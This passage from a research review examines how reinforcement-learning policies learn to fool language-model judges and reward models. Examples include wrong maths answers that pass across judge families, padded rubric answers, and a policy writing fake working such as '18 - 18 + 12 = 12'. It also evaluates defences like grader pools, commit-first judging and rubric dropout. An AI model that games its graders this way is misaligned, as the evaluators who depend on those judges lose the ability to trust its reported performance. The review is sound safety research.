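The Llama judge seems to have resisted best, but its false-positive rate doesn't reflect all the damage. Its acceptance of correct answers also fell, from 75% to 65%, and the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers shrank from 27 points to 8.

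Deliberate attacks on language-model judges also often work on judges that the attacker never targeted. In Zhou's experiment, though, a policy that learned to score well with one judge also fooled Llama and Gemma without anyone intending it to.

The effect also appeared in some runs with a non-Qwen policy. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. When Zhou gave a Qwen judge the answers from two of the three inflated runs, its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% for one run and 64% for the other. The rate stayed about level on answers from a run without inflation.

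### Training against three families at once

Zhou also used the three-family rule as the reward, so an answer earned credit only if every judge accepted it. This is the most direct test here of whether a pool selects for universal exploits. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers that the whole pool accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't in the pool, accepted 56% of the wrong answers at first and 85% by the end.

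Training against a single judge raised Qwen3-14B's false-positive rate by 20 points, and training against the pool of three judges raised it by 29. The universal-exploit hypothesis predicts this, because requiring all three judges to agree rewards only the tricks that fool all of them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhou measured the pooled runs on a sample of 128 problems but the single-judge transfer on the full test set. Qwen3-14B is also from the same model family as the policy and one of the judges in the pool, so a judge from a fourth family would have been a cleaner test.

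The policy also had little room to increase its reward by improving its answers. Even when Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by only 3 points. The run shows that universal exploits exist for this pool and that training can find them, but not that training would favor them over better answers that the policy could learn to write.

### Why committing to an answer first works

Qwen3-4B, the judge in these experiments, solves 93% of the problems when it works them out on its own, but it accepted most wrong answers when it was given a finished solution. When Zhou told it to recompute the answer itself and to reject the solution if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

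Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing, and counted a solution as accepted only if the judge's result matched the solution's. The judge could see the solution throughout. Under this procedure, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.

Zhou attributes this to the judge anchoring on what it sees. The judge can go along with a fluent solution step by step without producing a number that contradicts it. Committing to its own answer first gives it a number to compare. With 128 problems, 1.2% is only about one wrong answer, but a stricter version on the full test set gave nearly the same result. In that version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the solution, and it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% after.

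This method also prevented the exploit when used as a training reward. When Zhou rewarded the policy for matching the judge's own blind solutions, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the reward did not make the policy better at maths.

Zhou tested how much the method depends on the judge's own ability by having judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs for each problem, then comparing their acceptance rates with the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first cut the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

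Extra computation may explain part of the improvement in some tests. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems blind could reason for up to 2,048.

### What happens when the policy can reason

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by requiring a fixed answer format and turning off its reasoning mode, so it solved only a fifth of grade-school problems. When Zhou allowed the policy to reason, on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy. After self-play, the judge's pass rate exceeded the policy's true accuracy by 9 points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment.

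A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so if 16% of answers are wrong, the overstatement can't exceed 16 points. The judge was still easy to fool, accepting 54% of the remaining wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the policy got 89% right and self-play didn't inflate the judge's scores.

The main result therefore applies to policies that fail most of the tasks they attempt, which can happen without any artificial handicap. On recent programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning turned on got 30% right, and when it judged its own answers before any training, it overestimated that score by 28 percentage points. Three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16% of its wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as if their errors had been independent.

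### Gains that stronger graders rejected

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) got a result that looks like the opposite of Zhou's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a grader that checked each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same criteria, but their verdicts were not used in training.

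Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and calculated the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training score kept climbing, while the reference models' score improved much less and levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

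HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same difference. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

Most of what the policy learned from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes didn't work on better graders. Typical mistakes were giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or touched on the right topic without making the required claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

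However, this measure would count a universal exploit as a real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the frontier models compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader, first with the rubric and then without it. The models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

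The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Any grader that applied these rubrics faithfully would have rewarded the same padding, so changing the grader couldn't have fixed the problem. The evidence comes from one training run per setting and relies on language models for the final judgment of quality.

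Stronger graders can also miss exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automated graders, describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the separate judge used as the gold standard. The policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Better judges and the exploits that remain

Wang's experiments show how a judge's quality affects both how much gaming occurs and how well it transfers. Wang tested 12 pairings of two small policies with eight judges from several families, and measured how far each policy moved its judge towards accepting everything. For example, a judge whose false-positive rate rises from 27% to 86% has moved about 81% of the way to 100%.

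Within each family, policies fooled larger judges less. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy moved the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters 98% of the way, the one with 3 billion 82% and the one with 7 billion 37%. But size didn't predict much across families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the same policy moved the Qwen judge 37% of the way, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

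How well the judge could tell this policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training was a better predictor of gaming. Wang measured this with AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. AUC had a correlation of −0.69 with the amount of gaming, but the interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14) because there were only 12 combinations. Late in training, even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers.

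Wang then gave the successful wrong answers to a judge from another family, Llama-3.2-3B. Exploits learned against the weakest Qwen judge barely transferred. They moved the Llama judge 5% of the way for one policy and −18% for the other. The negative figure means that the judge accepted those answers less often than the policy's original mistakes. Exploits learned against the two stronger Qwen judges moved it between 7% and 36% of the way. The comparison is rough because it uses only one outside judge and because the scoring program had misread some correct answers as wrong.

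### What decides whether an exploit transfers

An exploit seems to work on another grader if that grader shares whatever the exploit takes advantage of. GPT-4o-mini read criteria carelessly, and more careful graders rejected what it had let through. Zhou's policy exploited the method of looking at a finished solution and deciding whether it seems right. Judges from other model families judged the same way and made many of the same mistakes. The padding in Mahmoud's medical answers exploited the rubric, so it worked on every grader that used it.

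If this is right, rotating among models from different companies protects less than it appears to when the models all judge in the same way. In Zhou's experiments, requiring agreement from two more model families still let through more than half of the wrong answers, while changing how a single judge worked stopped nearly all of them.

Stronger graders make fewer mistakes, so there is less to exploit, but the mistakes they still make are more likely to be shared with other graders. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar errors, and Wang's exploits transferred better when they came from stronger judges. Upgrading every grader in a pool should therefore reduce gaming overall but make a larger share of the remaining gaming universal. The evidence for that larger share is mostly correlations and Wang's one small transfer test.

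The task also matters. Zhou's policy failed four in five problems and had little prospect of improving, so it could gain reward almost only by making its wrong answers look better. Mahmoud's policy could earn some of its reward by writing more complete answers. A judge can also resist gaming in maths by working out its own answer, but a medical question with a dozen criteria has no single answer to work out.

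An exploit can also exist without a policy ever finding it during training. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find.

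## Training runs against several graders at once

Counting the mistakes that graders share doesn't show what a policy learns when several graders supply its reward. In Zhou's run against judges from three model families, the policy ended up producing more wrong answers that fooled every judge, but it had little chance to get better at the task itself. Other experiments gave the policy more room to improve, and in the earliest of them, pooling graders seemed to prevent gaming almost completely.

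### The case for pooling

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' method for measuring overoptimization. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies, mostly with 44 million. Human labellers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, so they also made a noisy version of the proxies' training data, with 25% of the labels wrong.

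Each pool had five proxies built on the same pretrained network and trained on identical data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules are conservative because one low score can outweigh several high ones.

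In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, pooling the proxies' scores raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Both conservative pooling rules prevented overoptimization entirely, while taking the mean prevented it only with clean labels.

Percentages of a reward model's score depend on its arbitrary zero point, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model scored responses chosen by each kind of pool above those chosen by a single proxy on about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

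Reinforcement learning was a harder test, in which the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves further from its starting point. Eliminating overoptimization with a single proxy required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. With the small penalty, the pools' results stayed stable even over 10,000 training steps instead of the usual 3,000.

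The proxies' disagreement during training helps explain the benefit. The variance of the noisy proxies' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some proxies rated much more highly than others, as we would expect if it were exploiting specific graders. Choosing the proxy with the lowest error on held-out comparisons wouldn't have avoided the problem, because that error didn't predict whether a proxy would later fail.

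### Pools with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and made their pools more diverse. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Within each size, the five versions differed only in their random seeds, which changed both the starting values and the sample of text the model learned from. They fine-tuned every version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source.

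On familiar data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter ones agreed with human choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they didn't.

Part of each reward model's gain appeared only in its own scores. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when the chosen summaries were scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the original gain, when they were scored by models with different pretraining.

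Pools of graders with different pretraining also protected better against gaming. The table shows how often the Reddit summary ranked best of 64 beat an ordinary summary from the same policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. The pools averaged their graders' scores.

| Size of each reward model | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
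| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Using reward models with different pretraining at least doubled the benefit of pooling in every row. Model size mattered more. A single 770-million-parameter reward model did better than five 220-million-parameter ones, even though the five have more parameters in total. The rule for combining scores mattered little, and the mean usually did at least as well as the conservative rules.

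For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies with different KL penalties, each until it had roughly stopped changing. A weaker penalty lets the policy optimize harder. These are the larger reward model's average scores for helpful replies when the training graders had 220 million parameters each.

| Weight of the KL penalty | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
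|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With one reward model, quality peaked at a weight of 0.1 and fell steeply at lower weights. With a pool of reward models with different pretraining, quality peaked higher, at a weight of 0.05, and then also declined. Pooling delayed overoptimization and made it milder.

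With 3-billion-parameter graders, the diverse pool's score was still rising at the weakest penalty tested. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the graders and could share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2 judged the pools' results better than those of single reward models, but its judgments also showed more cases in which harder optimization made the responses worse.

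### Exploits that survived pooling

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up from the 770-million-parameter reward models, and found five that the pools hadn't prevented.

In training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's replies turned into lists. This happened with three of the five individual reward models and also with the pool, so an exploit doesn't have to work equally well on every member to survive averaging. The human labellers had shown no preference for lists, which made up only about 8% of the replies in the preference data and were equally common among preferred and rejected replies.

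On Reddit posts, training against the pool doubled the length of both the summaries and the longest passage they copied from the post. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the reward models gave these preferences too much weight. On the factual task, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model rewarded summaries that said little, since they had less room for errors. Pooling brought only small gains on that task, and varying the reward models' pretraining added almost nothing.

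Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that graders in a pool disagree mostly about borderline cases. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't help there.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Greater diversity can't explain why Coste and colleagues reported a more favourable result than Eisenstein and colleagues. The graders in each of Coste and colleagues' pools shared their pretraining, and pools of that kind did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

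The kind of error in the labels is a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues added random errors, while real human preferences contain patterns, such as a slight preference for longer answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows why this difference could matter. Yue and Vance trained policies to answer factual questions, and one of their graders accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no pattern. After training, that grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. When a grader favoured long answers instead, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The policy could therefore reuse what it learned from a grader's preference for form, but not what it learned from random errors. Nearly all the exploits that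 survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' pools also concerned form. This evidence is indirect, because Yue and Vance studied what a policy learns from a grader, not what a reward model learns from noisy labels.

The two studies also measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues used the gold model's scores. If that model overrated long answers, a policy that learned to write them would have counted as improved. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists and measured lengths directly, so they could detect an exploit that every reward model rewarded.

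The two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization in reinforcement learning until they added a KL penalty, and both studies found that pools nearly always did better than single reward models. Afrin and Shihab also found a modest benefit from pooling on maths problems with known answers. When picking the best of 32 solutions, pools of five judges chose a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the pools' scores overstated the quality of the chosen solution less. Afrin and Shihab's small trial of training a policy was inconclusive.

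### Four graders and a late collapse

Coste and colleagues built all their reward models on one architecture, and so did Eisenstein and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used graders from four model families.

The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved grade-school maths problems. A grader read the problem, the solution and the final answer, then answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability the grader gave to "yes". In the first experiment, the policy graded its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when an answer key supplied the reward.

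A developer who stopped there would have seen no sign of gaming. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one example, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to know how much more to spend to reach the $18 minimum for free delivery. The policy gave the answer as 12 before doing any calculation. It then gave the order total as $18 and wrote "18 - 18 + 12 = 12".

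Rentschler and Roberts next averaged the rewards from four graders: the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy again rose at first and then collapsed late in training. The policy had learned templates that earned high rewards from most of the graders even though the solutions were wrong.

The reward averaged the logarithms of the graders' probabilities, which penalizes a single low probability more than a plain average does. Suppose three graders give "yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%. The plain average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as a single probability of 29%. A firm "no" from one grader therefore lowered the reward sharply, yet the policy still found templates that scored well.

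Unlike Zhou's policy, this one had become much better at maths before it began exploiting the graders. One likely reason is that the reward rises with the grader's confidence, so a correct solution rated 95% likely to be right earns less than a wrong one rated 99.9%. Once a policy solves most problems, it can gain more by raising the graders' confidence than by solving the few that remain.

The experiment used only one set of problems and small graders, and one of the four graders was the policy itself, which changed as it trained. Those changes probably didn't cause the collapse, since a frozen copy of the policy had worked about as well as the changing one when each was the only grader. But accuracy also peaked and then declined when SmolLM3 graded alone, so a pool of stronger graders might have lasted longer.

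### A small share of true answers

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by showing the grader the true answer for a fraction of the training problems before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of the evaluations included true answers, and declined slightly when only 1% did. These runs seem to have used the policy as its only grader, so giving one grader a few true answers worked better than adding three more graders without any.

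Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor the grader's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also explain why so few true answers were enough. In an example with invented numbers, a template raises the grader's probability of "yes" from 95% to 99.9%, which adds 0.05 to the reward. When the grader is given the true answer, it assigns a wrong solution only a 0.01% chance of being correct, which makes the reward about 9.2 lower than for a correct solution. If that happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.09 per problem, so a template that leads to wrong answers lowers the average reward. With a simple yes/no reward, the same 1% could lower the average by at most 0.01 per problem, and the template would still raise the reward overall. A developer who uses yes/no verdicts may therefore need a larger share of true answers.

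How a correctness check is combined with other rewards also matters. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B with an exact check of correctness plus a reward for brevity. When they added the two rewards together, the policy could earn as much from a short wrong answer as from a long correct one, and short answers were easier to produce. The policy solved only 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. Rewards for different goals aren't the same as rival graders of one goal, but the result suggests that adding an exact check to a pool as one more vote is risky, because the policy can ignore the check if the other votes are easier to win.

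### Leaving out disputed answers

The most encouraging recent result for pools of language-model judges comes from *Judging the Judges* by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions, using judges that scored each answer against a list of criteria. The choice of judge mattered a lot. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained versions scored 0.296 to 0.339 depending on which of five judges graded them during training.

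Averaging two judges from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 0.307. The two judges alone gave 0.296 and 0.338, so using only DeepSeek would have been better.

The pool did better when Liu and colleagues left out the answers on which the judges disagreed most. If the two ratings were at least three points apart on a ten-point scale, they replaced the answer's reward with the average of the other answers in its group, which in GRPO means the answer has no effect on the policy. This filter removed only about 5% of the answers but raised the score to 0.347, slightly higher than with the best single judge.

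The highest score, 0.364, came from a different pair, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, with more weight given to whichever judge was more certain of its rating. But GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of this gain may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the model trained with the best pool of judges scored 41.2%, and the one trained with the best single judge scored 40.6%. The test used half of the benchmark's 198 questions, so the difference is less than one question.

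Dropping disputed answers works against exploits that fool only one judge, much as Coste and colleagues' penalty on variance does, but it keeps any exploit that fools both. Liu and colleagues weren't testing for a late collapse and didn't train for as long as possible to provoke one. None of these experiments shows that a diverse pool prevents such a collapse by itself. Coste and colleagues' 10,000-step run came closest, but it also relied on a KL penalty and on a gold model instead of real answers.

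### When every judge has the same doubt

Pools of graders can also pass on shared errors to a policy that isn't gaming them. Yue and Vance gave their policies 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for "I don't know". To teach the policies to admit uncertainty, they made the graders strict, so that each accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

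Strict judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included 12 such capitals that the policy could name. Two policies trained with one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to refuse 82% and 98% of held-out questions about former-state capitals that they had previously answered correctly. Policies trained with strict judges could still produce the answers, and gave the right capital in at least 90% of these cases when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

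A majority vote of five judges from different developers didn't help. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers, and the policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The judges rejected too many of the same correct answers for a vote to fix the problem. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The policies' overall accuracy and refusal rates were similar to those of policies trained with equally strict random rejections, so a developer would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question to notice the loss.

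## Training runs in which the grader is resampled or retrained

In the pools described so far, every grader scored every answer. A direct test of rotation would use the same graders one at a time and compare the result with pooling, using the same number of grader calls. With four graders, 1,000 calls can score 1,000 answers under rotation but only 250 under pooling, so the rotated policy would train on more answers but with noisier rewards. Both runs would have to be long enough for a late collapse to appear, with an external anchor to track real quality.

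We know of no published run of this kind, so the central question still lacks a direct test. The rotating baselines in Nguyen and colleagues' *LASeR* come closest, but their final accuracies don't show whether gaming was delayed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* leaves adversarial training of judges, updated rubrics and ensembles to future work.

Other experiments change part of the grading by leaving out some criteria, retraining the reward model, or giving the judge an opponent's objections to read. Retraining often brings in new information about which answers are good, and that information may fully explain any improvement. A change that adds no outside information is a better test of the stable-target hypothesis.

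### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, which randomly changes the criteria that count toward the reward at each training step. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with an average of about 30 weighted criteria in medicine and 27 in science. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. With dropout, the reward counts only a random selection of at least three criteria. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

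The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and the same selection of criteria, called a mask, applied to all 16. GRPO compares answers within a group, so if each answer had its own mask, one could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions to produce the gold score. The effect was largest in the science runs with the 8-billion-parameter policy, all three of which peaked near step 200.

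| Criteria dropped at each step | Highest gold score | Gold score at step 600 | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 46.0% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 51.4% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 53.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropping half of the criteria made the fall only about a quarter smaller. Late in training, the ordinary policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer ran to the length limit. The policy trained with half the criteria dropped kept more of its content, meeting 56% of the benchmark criteria that asked for a comparison, compared with 42% for the ordinary policy.

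Slower optimization alone doesn't explain the difference. At step 600, the proxy grader, GPT-4o-mini, passed almost the same share of the science benchmark's criteria for both policies, 89.5% without dropout and 88.3% with half the criteria dropped. The gold judge passed 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it, so more of the dropout policy's proxy score reflected criteria it had actually met. Yang and colleagues also extended these runs from about 1.3 passes through the training data to two, and dropout's advantage persisted.

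In medicine, dropping half the criteria raised the same policy's average gold score between steps 400 and 600 only from 28.2% to 30.1%. Across both subjects, three model sizes and two dropout rates, dropout raised this late average in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. But nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine with half the criteria dropped, where one run averaged 26.2% and a second 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Gains of one to three points could therefore be chance, although the 8-billion-parameter science gains of six to seven points are less likely to be.

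### Why random omission might help

As with a random choice of grader, random omission leaves the policy pursuing the full rubric on average, so any benefit must come from the added noise or from GRPO's rescaling of rewards. Yang and colleagues show that if each criterion drops out with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and the noise in that lead has variance

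f(1 − f) × [(w₁δ₁)² + (w₂δ₂)² + … + (w_Kδ_K)²]

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and δ_k is the difference between the answer's mark on it (1 or 0) and the group's average mark.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points on eight criteria worth half a point each. With f = ½, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.71. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvement.

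Those formulas leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which may matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a template satisfies a generic criterion worth 4 points and a better answer satisfies a content criterion worth 1 point. On the full rubric, the template wins every comparison. If each criterion is independently dropped half the time, the template wins half of the comparisons, the better answer wins a quarter, and the rest are ties. In a group of two, GRPO rescales a 1-point win to the same size as a 4-point win, so dropping criteria cuts the template's average advantage to a quarter of what it was. Without rescaling, it would fall only to half. The advantage is still positive, so the policy still learns the template, but more slowly.

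A scoring rule can also change at every step without helping. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to whichever criteria best separate the answers in the current group. In one medical run, its late gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for fixed weights. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also plausibly arise because the criteria that best separate answers are the ones the policy is just learning to exploit.

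### Near-duplicate criteria

Many rubrics have overlapping criteria. One medical question asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric has three separate criteria for stating the upper age limit, explaining it, and giving it its own section. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains to reward much the same content.

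Such overlap makes dropout much less effective. Yang and colleagues measured this on saved answers to eight science prompts. With half of the criteria removed, the full-rubric scores still accounted for about 80% of the variation in the reduced scores.

Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so all three age-limit criteria disappear together half the time. Compared with dropping criteria separately at the same rate, it raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is unreliable. That policy had two runs of each method, and the gain compares the later runs. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

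Rotating among graders that share a weakness has the same problem. Rubric Dropout was limited in a more basic way, because GPT-4o-mini marked every criterion in every run. A policy that has learned to get undeserved credit from that judge can keep doing so whichever criteria count. This may be one reason the gold score kept falling.

### New labels between rounds

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model that grades those answers, and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied four rounds of this process. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model, which had 70 million parameters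 in most runs, on these preferences and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero as the policy moved further from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept gold scores above zero at the same distance. The gains shrank after three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

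A reward model trained on every comparison so far did better than one trained on only the newest 1,000 or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds. Having more data probably explains part of this, since Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data reduces overoptimization. But the reward model trained on only the newest comparisons still prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first round's model had. So it also helped that the labels covered the kinds of answers the improved policy was writing.

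These results can't show that changing the grader helps by itself, because every round also added 1,000 new verdicts from the gold model. The gold model also provided the final scores, so any exploit it scored highly would have counted as an improvement. Reusing old information helped less. With the small reward models, averaging the scores of all the models trained so far was not significantly better than using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the average or the minimum worked much better, and nearly as well as training on all the data.

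Improving the grader didn't fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When the researchers carried the policy over between rounds, it overoptimized again in the second round and its outputs became less varied. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. Starting each round from a blend of old and new parameters produced steady improvement on average, but the most severely overoptimized runs didn't recover. A developer who changes graders only after noticing gaming may therefore need to restart the policy too.

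### Updates at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model after every step of policy training. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved maths problems, and the reward model took the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input. Each update trained the reward model to score a correct solution above a wrong one.

The correct labels came from the reference answers. A rule-based program checked the policy's solutions against these answers, and the method picked one that matched. A language model then altered this solution so that it ended in a wrong answer, and the program confirmed the mismatch. In a separate test, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions.

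With a fixed reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, and accuracy on a benchmark of mixed maths problems fell from 58% to below 52%. Final accuracy on grade-school problems was 31%, down from 74% before training. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy on grade-school problems rose to 77%.

This result is weaker evidence for changing the grader than it appears, because every update also passed on information from the answer key. Hong and colleagues trained another policy using only the rule-based program as its reward. It averaged 57.5% across five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for the policy with the updated reward model and 54.9% for the untrained model. Rewards from the key alone, with no learned grader to exploit, therefore produced a gain of 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the updated reward model. To isolate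 the effect of changing the grader, the experiment would have needed a run that kept updating the reward model without the key.

Giving the grader the reference answer wasn't enough alone, since the fixed reward model had it too. The updates also didn't make the reward model more accurate in general. Its accuracy on an answer-checking benchmark stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The updates probably corrected its grading of the kinds of solutions the policy was writing at the time, which a fixed benchmark wouldn't measure.

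An experiment with video shows that continual updates can also fail. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained a video generator against a reward model that scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal format. They kept refitting the reward model to score good real videos above the generator's latest output. When they trained the generator only to maximize its score, the share of its videos with noticeable movement rose from 68% to between 84% and 90%, then fell below 20% as it began making nearly still videos, which do well on measures of consistency between frames.

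The generator stayed stable when its own objective tied it to real videos. It gained no more reward once its video scored as high as a real one for the same prompt, and another term kept the two videos' features similar. At step 600, more than 80% of its videos still contained movement, but Su and colleagues report no later results for this version. Step 600 may be too early to judge, because one of the unstable runs still showed movement in 78% of its videos at step 400 and had collapsed by step 750.

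### Searching for a reward model's weaknesses

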